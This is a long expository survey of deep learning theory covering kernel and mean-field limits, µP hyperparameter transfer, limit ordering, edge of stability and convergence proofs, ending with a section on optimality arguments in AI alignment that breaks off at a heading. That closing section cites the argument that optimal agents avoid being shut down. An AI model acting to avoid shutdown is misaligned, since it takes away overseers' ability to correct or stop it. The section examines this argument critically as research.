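The theoretical argument also has a gap, because it addresses only the training loss. It shows that suitable output weights exist and that gradient descent on the output weights stops only where no small change to the hidden neurons would reduce that loss either. But when a model can fit its training data in many ways, two methods can both reach zero loss and still make very different predictions on new inputs. On the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues, for example, methods with fixed features need far more examples than a network that learns features. Having infinitely many frozen features doesn't remove this difference, since kernel methods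 already have infinitely many.

Sernau's kernel also differs from the one that Jacot and colleagues derived, because Sernau freezes the hidden weights completely on the grounds that they hardly move in the limit. The calculation for one hidden layer shows that the weights' tiny movements can still account for half of the kernel.

The optimizer explains little of what Vyas and colleagues found, because they trained the network and its kernels in the same way. The network kept its advantage when they trained without momentum, and also when they used the whole data set at every step. Plain gradient descent works well for convolutional networks on images, but transformers are hard to train without Adam. Sernau's explanation therefore plausibly accounts for more of the gap in language models than in image classifiers.

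### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

The lazy-training approximation fits better when training starts from a network that has already learned useful features. One can compute a tangent kernel from the gradients at any weights, and at pretrained weights the kernel reflects what the network has learned. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, regression with this kernel should predict the result.

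Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words and has about 125 million weights. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and added a prompt to turn each task into a missing-word problem. For a film review, the prompt could be "It was" followed by a blank, and the model compared "great" and "terrible" as ways to fill it.

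| Task (64 examples per label) | Fine-tuning with gradient descent | Kernel from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Is a sentence subjective? | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| What is a news item about? | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| What kind of answer does a question ask for? | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues counted a task as solved if the kernel reached at least 90 percent of fine-tuning's score. They reported that it solved 12 of the 14 tasks, although the average scores for 64 examples and plain gradient descent meet that standard on 11.

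Malladi and colleagues also checked whether a linear approximation could reproduce the fine-tuned model and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same, because similar accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning was lazy. Eight tasks passed these tests consistently. For the news task, the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy, perhaps because the best learning rate was too large. The thresholds were lenient. For instance, the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying measurements.

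On tasks where the kernel came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning when both used a prompt, the gap could reach 16 points without one. The prompt for classifying questions was just a colon, which may be why the kernel did so badly on that task. Malladi and colleagues explain the effect of the prompt with a limit theorem. It assumes that as a pretrained model gets wider, its error on the prompted task goes to zero even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then has little left to correct, so its dynamics become lazy. At a fixed width, this describes fine-tuning reasonably well on tasks the model can almost do already, but poorly on tasks that are new to it.

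They also used the kernel to explain why LoRA works. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. At the start of training, LoRA's gradients are random projections of the full gradients. Random projections approximately preserve the similarity between vectors, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and lazy fine-tuning gives nearly the same result with far fewer trainable weights. The explanation applies only where full fine-tuning is lazy.

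Evidence from image models is mixed. Malladi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which kernels from pretrained weights came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image tasks. In 2023 Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that a linear approximation around the pretrained weights was clearly less accurate than the fine-tuned model.

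In the main experiments, each language task had at most 384 training examples, and the model was small by current standards. Developers now often fine-tune on far more data, or use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The theorem's assumption fails for such problems. Malladi and colleagues' kernel also describes only the early steps of Adam. They cite a proof by Etai Littwin and Greg Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when the batches are large.

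## How the choice of scaling changes the infinite-width limit

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit depends on dividing a network's output by √N, where N is the width. In 2018 several research groups divided by N instead and raised the learning rate to match. Infinitely wide networks scaled this way still train, but unlike in the NTK limit, their hidden neurons change substantially and learn features.

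### Dividing by N instead of √N

The network with one hidden layer is now

f(x) = [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)] / N

Each weight's derivative is about 1/N instead of 1/√N. At the old learning rate, each weight would move by about 1/N and change the output by about 1/N², so all the weights together would change it by only about 1/N. Multiplying the learning rate by N corrects this. With 10,000 neurons, the typical sizes for one training step are:

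| | Output divided by √N | Output divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | η | 10,000η |
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Effect of that movement on the output | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total change in the output | 1 | 1 |

The output changes equally in both cases, but with the 1/N scaling each weight has to move 100 times as far.

Because the neurons now change during training, the kernel Θ no longer stays constant.

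This is easy to calculate for a linear network, where φ(z) = z. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with the target 1, the loss is half the squared error, and η is 0.5. In the limit, the initial output is 0. One step changes each aᵢ to aᵢ + 0.5wᵢ and each wᵢ to wᵢ + 0.5aᵢ. The output, which is the average of aᵢwᵢ, becomes 1, and Θ rises from 2 to 2.5. Under the 1/√N scaling with 10,000 neurons and the same initial output, the output also becomes 1, but Θ rises only to 2.00005.

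The infinite network can be described without tracking individual neurons, by the share of neurons that have each combination of weights. Training gradually changes this distribution. Each neuron responds to the network's total output, to which it contributes almost nothing. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory because an average field replaces the interactions between individual particles.

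Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, illustrate this with a wide network that has two inputs. When they plotted each trained neuron's two input weights as a point, the points formed a cloverleaf. They then kept the trained network fixed and trained 2,048 new neurons to work with it, each independently of the others. The new neurons formed the same cloverleaf and together had a very similar loss. When the fixed network was more kernel-like, the new neurons did not match it.

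### One multiplier at fixed width

Infinite width isn't needed to see the difference. Simon and colleagues reproduced a 2019 experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues with only 200 hidden neurons. The network had to imitate a smaller one with three ReLU neurons and two inputs, and its output was

f(x) = (α/200) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a₂₀₀φ(w₂₀₀·x)]

With α = 0.1, the weights grew considerably and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. With α = 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved.

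In this formula, α = 1 is the mean-field scaling and α = √200, or about 14, is the NTK scaling, so the experiment went beyond both. According to a calculation by Atanasov and colleagues, if one adjusts the learning rate so that the output trains at the same speed, the hidden neurons move by an amount inversely proportional to α. This movement then differs between the two networks by a factor of 300.

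A large multiplier can therefore make even a narrow network lazy.

### The kernel-or-features theorem

Dividing by √N and dividing by N are two of infinitely many possible rules. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a whole family of these parameterizations for networks of any depth. Each layer has two exponents and the network has a third:

- a multiplies the layer's weights by N^(−a),
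- b sets their initial standard deviation to N^(−b),
- c sets the learning rate to ηN^(−c).

Different exponents can describe the same training run. If one raises a by some amount in every layer, lowers b by the same amount and lowers c by twice that amount, the network computes the same function at every step.

Some scalings are useless in the limit because the activations or outputs grow without bound or the function never changes. Yang and Hu proved that under every other scaling, either the last hidden layer's activations change by an order-one amount or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both.

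An intermediate scaling rule can still give a kernel limit. For example, we can divide the output of a network with one hidden layer of N neurons by N^(3/4) and multiply the learning rate by √N. Each weight then moves by about N^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 neurons and 0.01 for 100 million. This goes to zero as N grows, so the limit is a kernel, even though the features change noticeably at any practical width. Finite networks can lie anywhere between the two kinds of limit in the theorem.

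The proof covers fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent whose activation function φ is tanh or a smoothed ReLU. Yang and Hu expect the theorem to hold for most nonlinear φ. It fails for a linear network with one hidden layer when only the first layer is trained, because that network both learns features and follows a kernel. The theorem assumes a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity.

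They also proved that the network's output before training is zero in every feature-learning limit. These limits therefore lack the random initial function that made single finite networks less accurate than their kernels in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

### What happens under the default rules

Common software defaults to the standard parameterization, which differs from both scalings. This parameterization sets the initial variance of a layer's weights to one divided by the number of its inputs, and it uses one learning rate for all layers. The choice of variance keeps activations at a reasonable size before training, when positive and negative terms largely cancel and a sum of N of them is of order √N.

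Training correlates the terms, which makes their sum of order N, so with a fixed learning rate the output after one step grows in proportion to the width. To prevent this, the learning rate has to fall as 1/N. Hidden activations then change by only about 1/√N, which puts the standard parameterization in the kernel regime.

But ordinary networks do learn features. This doesn't contradict Yang and Hu's result, which, as they point out, concerns only the infinite limit. At a width of 4,096, 1/√N is 1.6 percent, and a few hundred steps in similar directions can add up to a large change. Yang and Hu also cite a toy model in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width, so going from a thousand neurons to a million would only double the number of steps.

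People also choose learning rates by trial rather than by the 1/N rule. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, reports such a search for networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. Between widths 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of 10, whereas the 1/N rule implies a factor of 32. If this pattern continued, the output would eventually blow up, but at these widths the larger learning rates leave more room for feature learning than the limit suggests.

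### The maximal update parameterization, layer by layer

Yang and Hu also proved that exactly one rule in their family lets every layer contribute as much as possible without a blow-up, if rules that describe the same training runs are counted as one. They named it the maximal update parameterization (µP). For networks with one hidden layer, µP is the mean-field scaling.

*Tensor Programs V* gives the rules in a convenient form. One picks a base width at which µP and the standard parameterization coincide, then scales from there. For stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, going from a base width of 128 to a width of 8,192 (64 times as wide) means:

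| Parameters | Initial variance, width 128 | Initial variance, width 8,192 | Learning rate, width 128 | Learning rate, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1/3,072 | 1/3,072 | η | 64η |
| First to second hidden layer | 1/128 | 1/8,192 | η | η |
| Second hidden layer to output | 1/128 | 1/524,288 | η | η/64 |
| Constants of the hidden neurons | 0 | 0 | η | 64η |

The standard parameterization would use a variance of 1/8,192 for the output weights, and η for every learning rate.

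The reasons for these factors follow from the way sums grow:

1. During training, the output weights line up with the activations that they multiply. Their updates therefore have N times the effect of a single update, and dividing their learning rate by N compensates.
2. The gradient for the earlier layers passes through the output weights, which are of order 1/N. Between the hidden layers, N aligned terms of order 1/N add up to an order-one change, so the learning rate can stay the same.
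3. The number of inputs doesn't grow with the width, so the first layer has no such sum to make up for its small gradients. Its learning rate has to grow in proportion to N.

Adam needs different factors because it already adjusts the step size for each weight. Transformers also need a change to attention, which usually divides the dot product of the query and key vectors by √d, where d is their length. µP divides by d instead, because training aligns the two vectors.

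### Tuning a small network to train a large one

People choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training, but trying many values on a very large model is too expensive. If the best values don't depend on width, people can find them on a narrow model and use them for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* calls this method µTransfer. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for a µP network of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

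The most controlled comparison used a translation model with 40 million parameters. In one procedure, the researchers tried 5 random settings on the full model. In the other, µTransfer, they used the same amount of computation to try 64 settings on a model a quarter as wide, then transferred the best to the full model. Over 25 repetitions, the median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for µTransfer. µTransfer nearly matched the software's default settings, which scored 35.40 and had presumably been tuned heavily. When the researchers transferred settings under the standard parameterization, training diverged.

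They also chose the training settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, by tuning a model with 13 million. The test loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683 with the new ones, and the whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

Settings found on a model with 40 million parameters were transferred with µP to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search used 7 percent as much compute as the final training run. The larger model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with the original settings. However, the retrained model used a different form of attention by mistake, and the µP model needed higher numerical precision because training kept diverging without it. The transferred settings worked well at that size, but these differences make it unclear how much of the improvement came from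 µP.

The method doesn't reliably transfer hyperparameters that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. *u-μP* (2024) reports that µP's learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, also transfers poorly across widths. A model of width 2,048 matched a µP model of width 4,096 after changes that included a new rule for that layer. *u-μP* attributes most of this gain to the new rule, which would mean that one imperfect scaling factor was about as harmful as halving the width.

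### Why transfer works at practical widths

A limit theorem alone can't explain these results. *Tensor Programs V* notes that if a narrow network were already close to its infinite-width limit, there would be no reason to train a wide one. For µTransfer to be useful, the best learning rate has to stabilize at a width where widening the network further still improves the loss.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) relates the benefit of tuning on a small model to two convergence rates. Suppose the best achievable loss at width N is within N^(−α) of its limit, and the best hyperparameters are within N^(−β) of theirs. Near the optimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in the hyperparameters, so a small error in them raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the error, or N^(−2β). For a large computing budget, tuning a small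 model and using its hyperparameters in the large one beats tuning the large one directly if and only if β is greater than α/2.

They proved this for tuning the regularization of a model with random, fixed features. Both α and β are 1 in that case, so a tenfold increase in width reduces the loss gap by a factor of 10 and the extra loss from using the small model's settings by a factor of 100.

It doesn't hold for every network trained with µP. In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer were trained to classify points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew toward 16,384, and β was only about α/2. In another, the best learning rate changed abruptly at a width of 8,192. Tuning on smaller models would not have revealed this change, even though the theory says that the best learning rate converges. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer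 under μP* (2025) proves this for linear networks, but as Ghosh and colleagues point out, convergence alone doesn't guarantee that tuning on smaller models saves compute.

For a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text with Adam, the best learning rate transferred almost perfectly from width 128 to width 2,048, even though the part of the loss that width can reduce fell by a factor of about four over that range, scaling with width N as N^(−0.52). To explain this, Ghosh and colleagues split each update into the few directions that changed the loss most and all the others. The 60 strongest directions in each weight matrix accounted for most of the improvement and behaved almost identically at every width. The remaining directions helped more in wider models, but their contribution depended little on the learning rate.

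The same model trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, made progress along many more directions, and the learning rate from width 128 was no longer good enough at large widths. This fits the explanation, but Ghosh and colleagues call their evidence qualitative, since measuring the rates precisely in language models would take too much computation. If they are right, µTransfer works partly because of properties of the data and the optimizer that the infinite-width theory doesn't include.

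### Whether wider networks become more kernel-like

Atanasov and colleagues show that the scaling rule can determine whether widening a network raises or lowers its test loss. They started with a 64-channel image network, set up so that it trained identically under the NTK scaling and µP. They then widened it under each rule and trained the wider networks on CIFAR-10 for a few passes through the data, keeping all other settings fixed. Test loss rose with width under the NTK scaling and fell under µP.

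The 64-channel network belongs to both sequences, so widening a network need not bring it closer to a kernel. The declines in accuracy that Vyas and colleagues saw at large widths also came from networks with the NTK scaling, so they are evidence about that scaling rather than about width in general.

µP is the set of scaling rules under which Atanasov and colleagues found networks close to their infinite-width behaviour at realistic sizes. In that 2023 study, with Nikhil Vyas and others, the loss curves began to coincide beyond a certain width, as did the outputs for individual test examples and the activations in the hidden layers. Averaging several narrow networks reduced the remaining gap but helped less than training a wider one. Most of the gap was therefore a systematic effect of finite width, and random initial weights explained only a smaller part.

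Yang and Hu had earlier calculated the infinite feature-learning limit exactly for two tasks, learning word vectors and recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. The limit did better than both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they got wider. Those calculations relied on linear networks, which are much easier to solve than the networks people use in practice.

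Dmitry and Lauren argue that it makes no sense to ask whether real models are in the mean-field or the kernel regime, because the distinction applies only to infinite networks. They would ask instead which limit describes a particular phenomenon. Kernels do quite well on handwritten digits, for example. For addition modulo a fixed number, they cite a mean-field calculation by Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel. It predicted the distribution of the trained weights and how much data the network needs before it stops memorizing and learns the rule. That work used Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent.

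Their objection is right about the label, but researchers can still measure how far a finite network's hidden activations move during training and test whether a fixed kernel predicts its outputs, as Malladi and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

### A critic changes his mind

In 2026 the paper by Simon and colleagues drew a sceptical response, *Quick Paper Review*. The critic thought the paper made a weak case that deep learning theory is useful. The critic saw rules for scaling hyperparameters, such as µP, as the notable exception, but said one could also find them by experiment or derive them from a simple toy model. Engineers had told the critic that such theories weren't useful in practice for large language models.

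A few days later the same critic published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The critic had regarded µP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but found on rereading the literature that Yang's methods grew out of earlier work at Google Brain on how signals travel through random networks, and also extended the mean-field limit of 2018. µP was therefore the product of a research tradition whose predictions had built on one another and held up in practice, and the critic conceded that this deserved more credit.

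The revision is based on the history of µP, not on new evidence that it works. The objection about toy models still applies, since the scaling factors do follow from a short calculation about sums. But it is a weak objection to a theory, because experiments confirmed what the calculation predicted, and the default rules had got this wrong.

The critic still doubts that theory can explain why trained networks generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns. The critic thinks the findings of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter are still strong evidence against the older generalization bounds, and that the work on infinite width doesn't address the puzzles those findings raised. This seems right, because µP fixes how much each layer changes but doesn't show whether the change is an improvement.

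One reader commented that µP only keeps activations at a stable size and seems unlikely to lead to understanding that matters for safety. The critic agreed that µP itself isn't relevant to safety, except that it might discourage people from using the NTK as their model of a neural network.

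## Order of limits and hidden constants

µP specifies how initial weights and learning rates should change with width while everything else stays fixed. But developers who build a larger model usually also add layers, collect more text and train for longer. A theory that sends only the width to infinity treats all these other quantities as small by comparison, which can change the result. Two limits commute if the result is the same whichever one comes first, and also if both quantities grow together at any relative speed.

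### Depth and width

The usual theory of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) fixes the depth and lets the width go to infinity, which removes all randomness from the kernel. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) found that in fully connected ReLU networks of finite width and depth, how random the kernel is depends on the ratio of depth to width.

A simpler quantity, the squared length of the signal that passes through the network, shows why. Each layer of an untrained network multiplies this squared length by a random factor. With the standard initialization for ReLU networks, the factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of 5/n, where n is the width. The factors are independent, so after d layers the average square of their product is

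(1 + 5/n)^d ≈ e^(5d/n)

| Width | Depth | Depth divided by width | Standard deviation of the squared length, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,200% |

If the width goes to infinity first, the expression becomes 1 at every depth and stays at 1 when the depth then goes to infinity. If the depth goes to infinity first, the expression grows without bound. Hanin and Nica proved that the kernel has the same exponential dependence, up to constant factors. Taking the width to infinity before the depth therefore hides randomness that persists at any size in networks whose depth equals their width.

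The same order of limits also hides changes in the kernel during training. After one gradient step on a single example, the average relative change in the kernel is proportional to

(d²/(n·n₀)) e^(5d/n)

where n₀ is the number of inputs. At a fixed depth this falls as 1/n, which agrees with Jacot and colleagues. If depth, width and the number of inputs grow in proportion, it doesn't shrink, so very deep networks might learn features even under the NTK scaling. However, the calculation covers only the first step, and a kernel that changes doesn't necessarily improve. Hanin and Nica also cite earlier results that such networks don't train stably unless d/n is fairly small. They conjecture that there is a useful regime in which d/n is small but not zero.

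GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of 0.008. In a plain network, that ratio would give a standard deviation of about 20 percent. But GPT-3 is a residual network, in which each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so the calculation is different.

### Residual networks

Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, studied networks whose layers compute

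Y_ℓ = Y_(ℓ−1) + W_ℓ φ(Y_(ℓ−1))/√L

where L is the number of layers. The factor 1/√L keeps the output from blowing up, and it also limits the randomness. Each layer now changes the squared length by a random relative amount with a variance of about 2/(nL), so all L layers together contribute about 2/n at any depth. For a thousand layers of width 1,000, that is a standard deviation of 4.5 percent instead of 1,200.

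They proved that the hidden values approach the same bell curve no matter how width n and depth L go to infinity, with an error of at most C(1/√n + 1/√L). In their simulations, a plain network of width 500 and depth 500 produced far more extreme values than a bell curve would, but a residual network of the same size didn't. The infinite-depth limit also approximated shallow networks well. For one standard choice of input, the variance of a hidden value in a very wide network is 1.61 with five layers, 1.644 with fifty, and 1.648 in the limit.

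This theorem covers only untrained networks. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extended the result to other scaling factors but did not settle whether it holds during training. The initial weights of different layers are independent, but a gradient update to one layer depends on all the others, so the earlier proofs do not apply once training begins.

*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) solves a simplified case without the nonlinear function φ. It uses gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, and µP for the width. With these choices, the output after any fixed number of training steps approaches the same limit however width and depth grow.

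Without clipping, the limits commute for a typical network but not for the average squared output over all initial weights. After one step, the output is close to its limit with a probability that goes to 1 as width and depth grow. But at any fixed width, the average of its square goes to infinity with depth, because rare initial weights produce very large outputs. Similarly, a number that is N with probability 1/N and otherwise 0 is almost always 0 for large N, but its average square is N.

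The constant in the error bound for clipped training depends on the number of steps, which the theorem keeps fixed as the network grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover larger networks that are also trained for longer.

There is also more than one infinite-depth limit. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth L, rather than by √L, gives a limit in which hidden values change smoothly from layer to layer instead of wandering randomly. Simon and colleagues report that transformers trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

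### Width and data

An infinitely wide network can fit every example in a fixed data set, including the noise. Simon and colleagues point out that this limit can't reproduce the scaling laws that relate loss to model size. Once the size is infinite, only the data can still vary. Hoffmann and colleagues' full formula for language models shows what gets lost:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/P^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

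where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16. Sending P to infinity first removes the second term, and sending D to infinity first removes the third. But someone who has to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text needs both.

Taking two limits one after the other can miss the main effect even when both orders give the same result. In the earlier example of linear regression with p parameters and n examples, the error from label noise goes to zero if n goes to infinity at fixed p, and also if p goes to infinity at fixed n. If both grow at a fixed ratio, with p equal to 1.1 times n, the error approaches 10 times the noise variance. The peak of double descent appears only in this kind of joint limit.

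For a neural network, one also has to choose whether to fix the ratio of data to width or of data to weights. A hidden layer of width N that follows another of the same width has N² weights. If the data grow in proportion to the width, the number of examples per weight therefore goes to zero, while if they grow in proportion to the weights, the number of examples per neuron goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues think a theory of how to allocate compute will probably need to fix the ratio of data to weights, because Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing the two in proportion.

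### Step size and training time

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size η goes to zero, with time t corresponding to t/η steps. Theorists often analyze gradient flow first because a smooth curve is easier to handle than a series of jumps. How small the steps must be for gradient flow to approximate gradient descent well depends on the curvature of the loss.

For the loss ½ax², gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa at every step. With η = 0.1 and a = 19, the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign each time but shrinks. With a = 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large. Gradient descent diverges when a exceeds 2/η. Under gradient flow, x shrinks smoothly for every positive a.

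The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). According to classical theory, the step size η should be small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training networks on the whole data set at each step. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. With very small steps, the sharpness rose through almost all of training. With a step size of η = 0.01, it rose until it reached 2/η, or 200. The weights then jumped back and forth along the sharpest direction, farther each time, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

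However, training didn't diverge. The loss often rose briefly but kept falling over longer periods, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. In a similar run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and the sharpness immediately began to rise toward 300. They call this regime the edge of stability and found it in many image networks and a small transformer.

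Avoiding this regime would make training very slow. For VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping gradient descent stable would require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps. The edge of stability for that larger step size is a sharpness of 12.5, so the faster run should have stayed in regions with less than a hundredth of the peak sharpness under gradient flow.

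The order of limits matters here too. If the step size goes to zero first, gradient descent follows gradient flow over any finite training time, but at a fixed step size η it leaves that path once the sharpness reaches 2/η. Infinite width can also hide this departure. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks, and in the NTK limit it doesn't rise at all.

The 2/η rule applies only to training on the whole data set. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches both reduce it. Some networks, including the transformer, didn't follow gradient flow closely even before reaching the edge.

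### A flow with a curvature penalty

In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues explained why gradient descent doesn't diverge at the edge of stability. A simple loss that shows the mechanism is

½yx² − y

The curvature in the x direction is y, and the −y term in the loss makes gradient descent increase y. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds η(1 − ½x²) to y. While y is below 2/η, x shrinks and y grows. Once y is above 2/η, x alternates in sign and grows in magnitude until x² exceeds 2, which makes y fall. At y = 2/η and x² = 2, x changes sign at every step and y stays the same. Under gradient flow, x goes to zero and y grows forever.

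*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) uses this idea to describe the average path of the weights by a smooth flow. Suppose the weights jump between two points at a distance s on either side of that path. The ordinary slopes in the jumping direction cancel on average, but the changes in curvature don't. To leading order, the average gradient is therefore the gradient of

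loss + ½s² × curvature

so the jumps act as a penalty on curvature. In the simplest case, the flow sets s² to whatever value keeps the sharpness at 2/η.

The central flow accurately predicted long training runs in experiments. Computing it takes so much computation that it is practical only for small networks and data sets. It becomes less accurate at very large step sizes and may not work well for networks with ReLU. But it shows that gradient descent at practical step sizes can follow a smooth path that differs from the path of ordinary gradient flow.

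### Widths in convergence proofs

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent fits any training labels if the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and its width must be at least of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)

where n is now the number of training examples, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between training examples.

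The sixth power comes from comparing two distances:

1. If each neuron's weights move by less than about δλ₀/n², few neurons switch on or off for any example, and the kernel stays close to its initial value.
2. As long as the kernel stays close to that value, the error shrinks exponentially and no neuron moves farther than about n/(λ₀√(δm)), where m is the width.
3. For the second distance to be smaller than the first, √m must exceed n³/(λ₀²δ^(3/2)). Squaring this gives the required width.

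For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ is 1.6 × 10²⁸, more than twice the number of atoms in a human body. Allowing a 10 percent probability of failure multiplies this by 1,000. For inputs of length 1, λ₀ is at most ½, which multiplies it by at least another 16. The required width is therefore at least 2.5 × 10³² neurons, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant.

Du and colleagues wrote that they used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof clean, and that they expected the requirement to come down. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset via gradient descent* (2019) soon lowered the exponent to two. In the same year, Kenji Kawaguchi and Jiaoyang Huang proved convergence for deep networks whose total number of weights grows only about in proportion to the number of examples. These theorems make different assumptions about the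 network and the data, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

| For 50,000 examples | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, n⁶ alone | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Du and colleagues, δ = 0.1 and λ₀ = ½ | 2.5 × 10³² |
| Quadratic requirement, n² alone | 2.5 billion |
| Network that fitted random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments | 512 |

The proof's step size is just as unrealistic. With λ₀ = ½ and the unspecified constant set to 1, training would take about 140 billion passes through the data to reduce the squared error by a factor of 1,000.

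All of this is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition: training succeeds above the threshold width but may also succeed below it. The network with 512 neurons fitted 99.3 percent of its random labels, so the conclusion nearly held at a tiny fraction of the width the theorem requires. To show that narrow networks can't fit their training data, a different theorem would have to prove that training fails below some width.

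The threshold does call the explanation into question. The proof works because the neurons hardly move, and Wenger and colleagues' measurements showed that practical networks violate that condition. The theorem doesn't apply to networks of ordinary width, and its proof can't explain why they fit their training data either.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues compare neural networks to numerical solutions of equations such as those for heat flow. A computer divides space and time into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer. Width and depth may correspond to the fineness of the grid, and perhaps learning rate, batch size and the amount of data do too. According to the Discretization Hypothesis, practical networks are noisy, finite versions of infinite ones, and finite size typically worsens performance but saves data, time, memory and computation.

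A refutation would need a general benefit of finite size that can't be achieved in any other way, and it is hard to rule out other ways. For example, large steps keep the sharpness low. If low sharpness improved predictions on new data (which Cohen and colleagues don't claim), this would be a benefit of finite step size, but a smooth flow with a curvature penalty could have much the same effect. Likewise, narrow networks sometimes outperform wide ones under the NTK scaling, but wider networks did better under µP in Atanasov and colleagues' experiments.

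In both cases, supporters can defend the hypothesis by switching to a different limit. Someone solving the heat equation on a grid knows in advance which equation the grid approximates, but the equation a neural network approximates depends on the scaling rules for width and depth and on the ratio of data to weights. The hypothesis would be easier to test if its supporters fixed these rules before measuring. It would then be in doubt if networks of some moderate size kept outperforming all larger ones trained under the same rules, and no change to how the larger ones were trained closed the gap.

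## Theorems about optimal agents applied to trained networks

Several arguments in AI alignment rely on an optimality limit, in which training has found the best possible policy (a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation) for its objective. In these arguments, a theorem shows that an optimal agent has some property, such as avoiding being shut down. The author then infers that strong trained systems will have it too, because training favours whatever performs best.

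In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth introduced the term "selection theorem" for results meant to support the second step. A selection theorem shows what kind of agent a selection process (such as natural selection, market competition or the training of a network) will favour across a broad class of environments. For example, it might show whether the agent has a single consistent goal or contains a model of the world.

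Few existing theorems meet that description. Wentworth acknowledges that his own examples mostly don't deal with selection directly. They show that a strategy without the property is dominated, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. He expects the better strategy to be selected, all else equal, but in training all else is often not equal. For example, a network that computes the parity of 30 secret bits dominates one that guesses, but gradient descent produced a network that guesses in experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

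### Three final states against one

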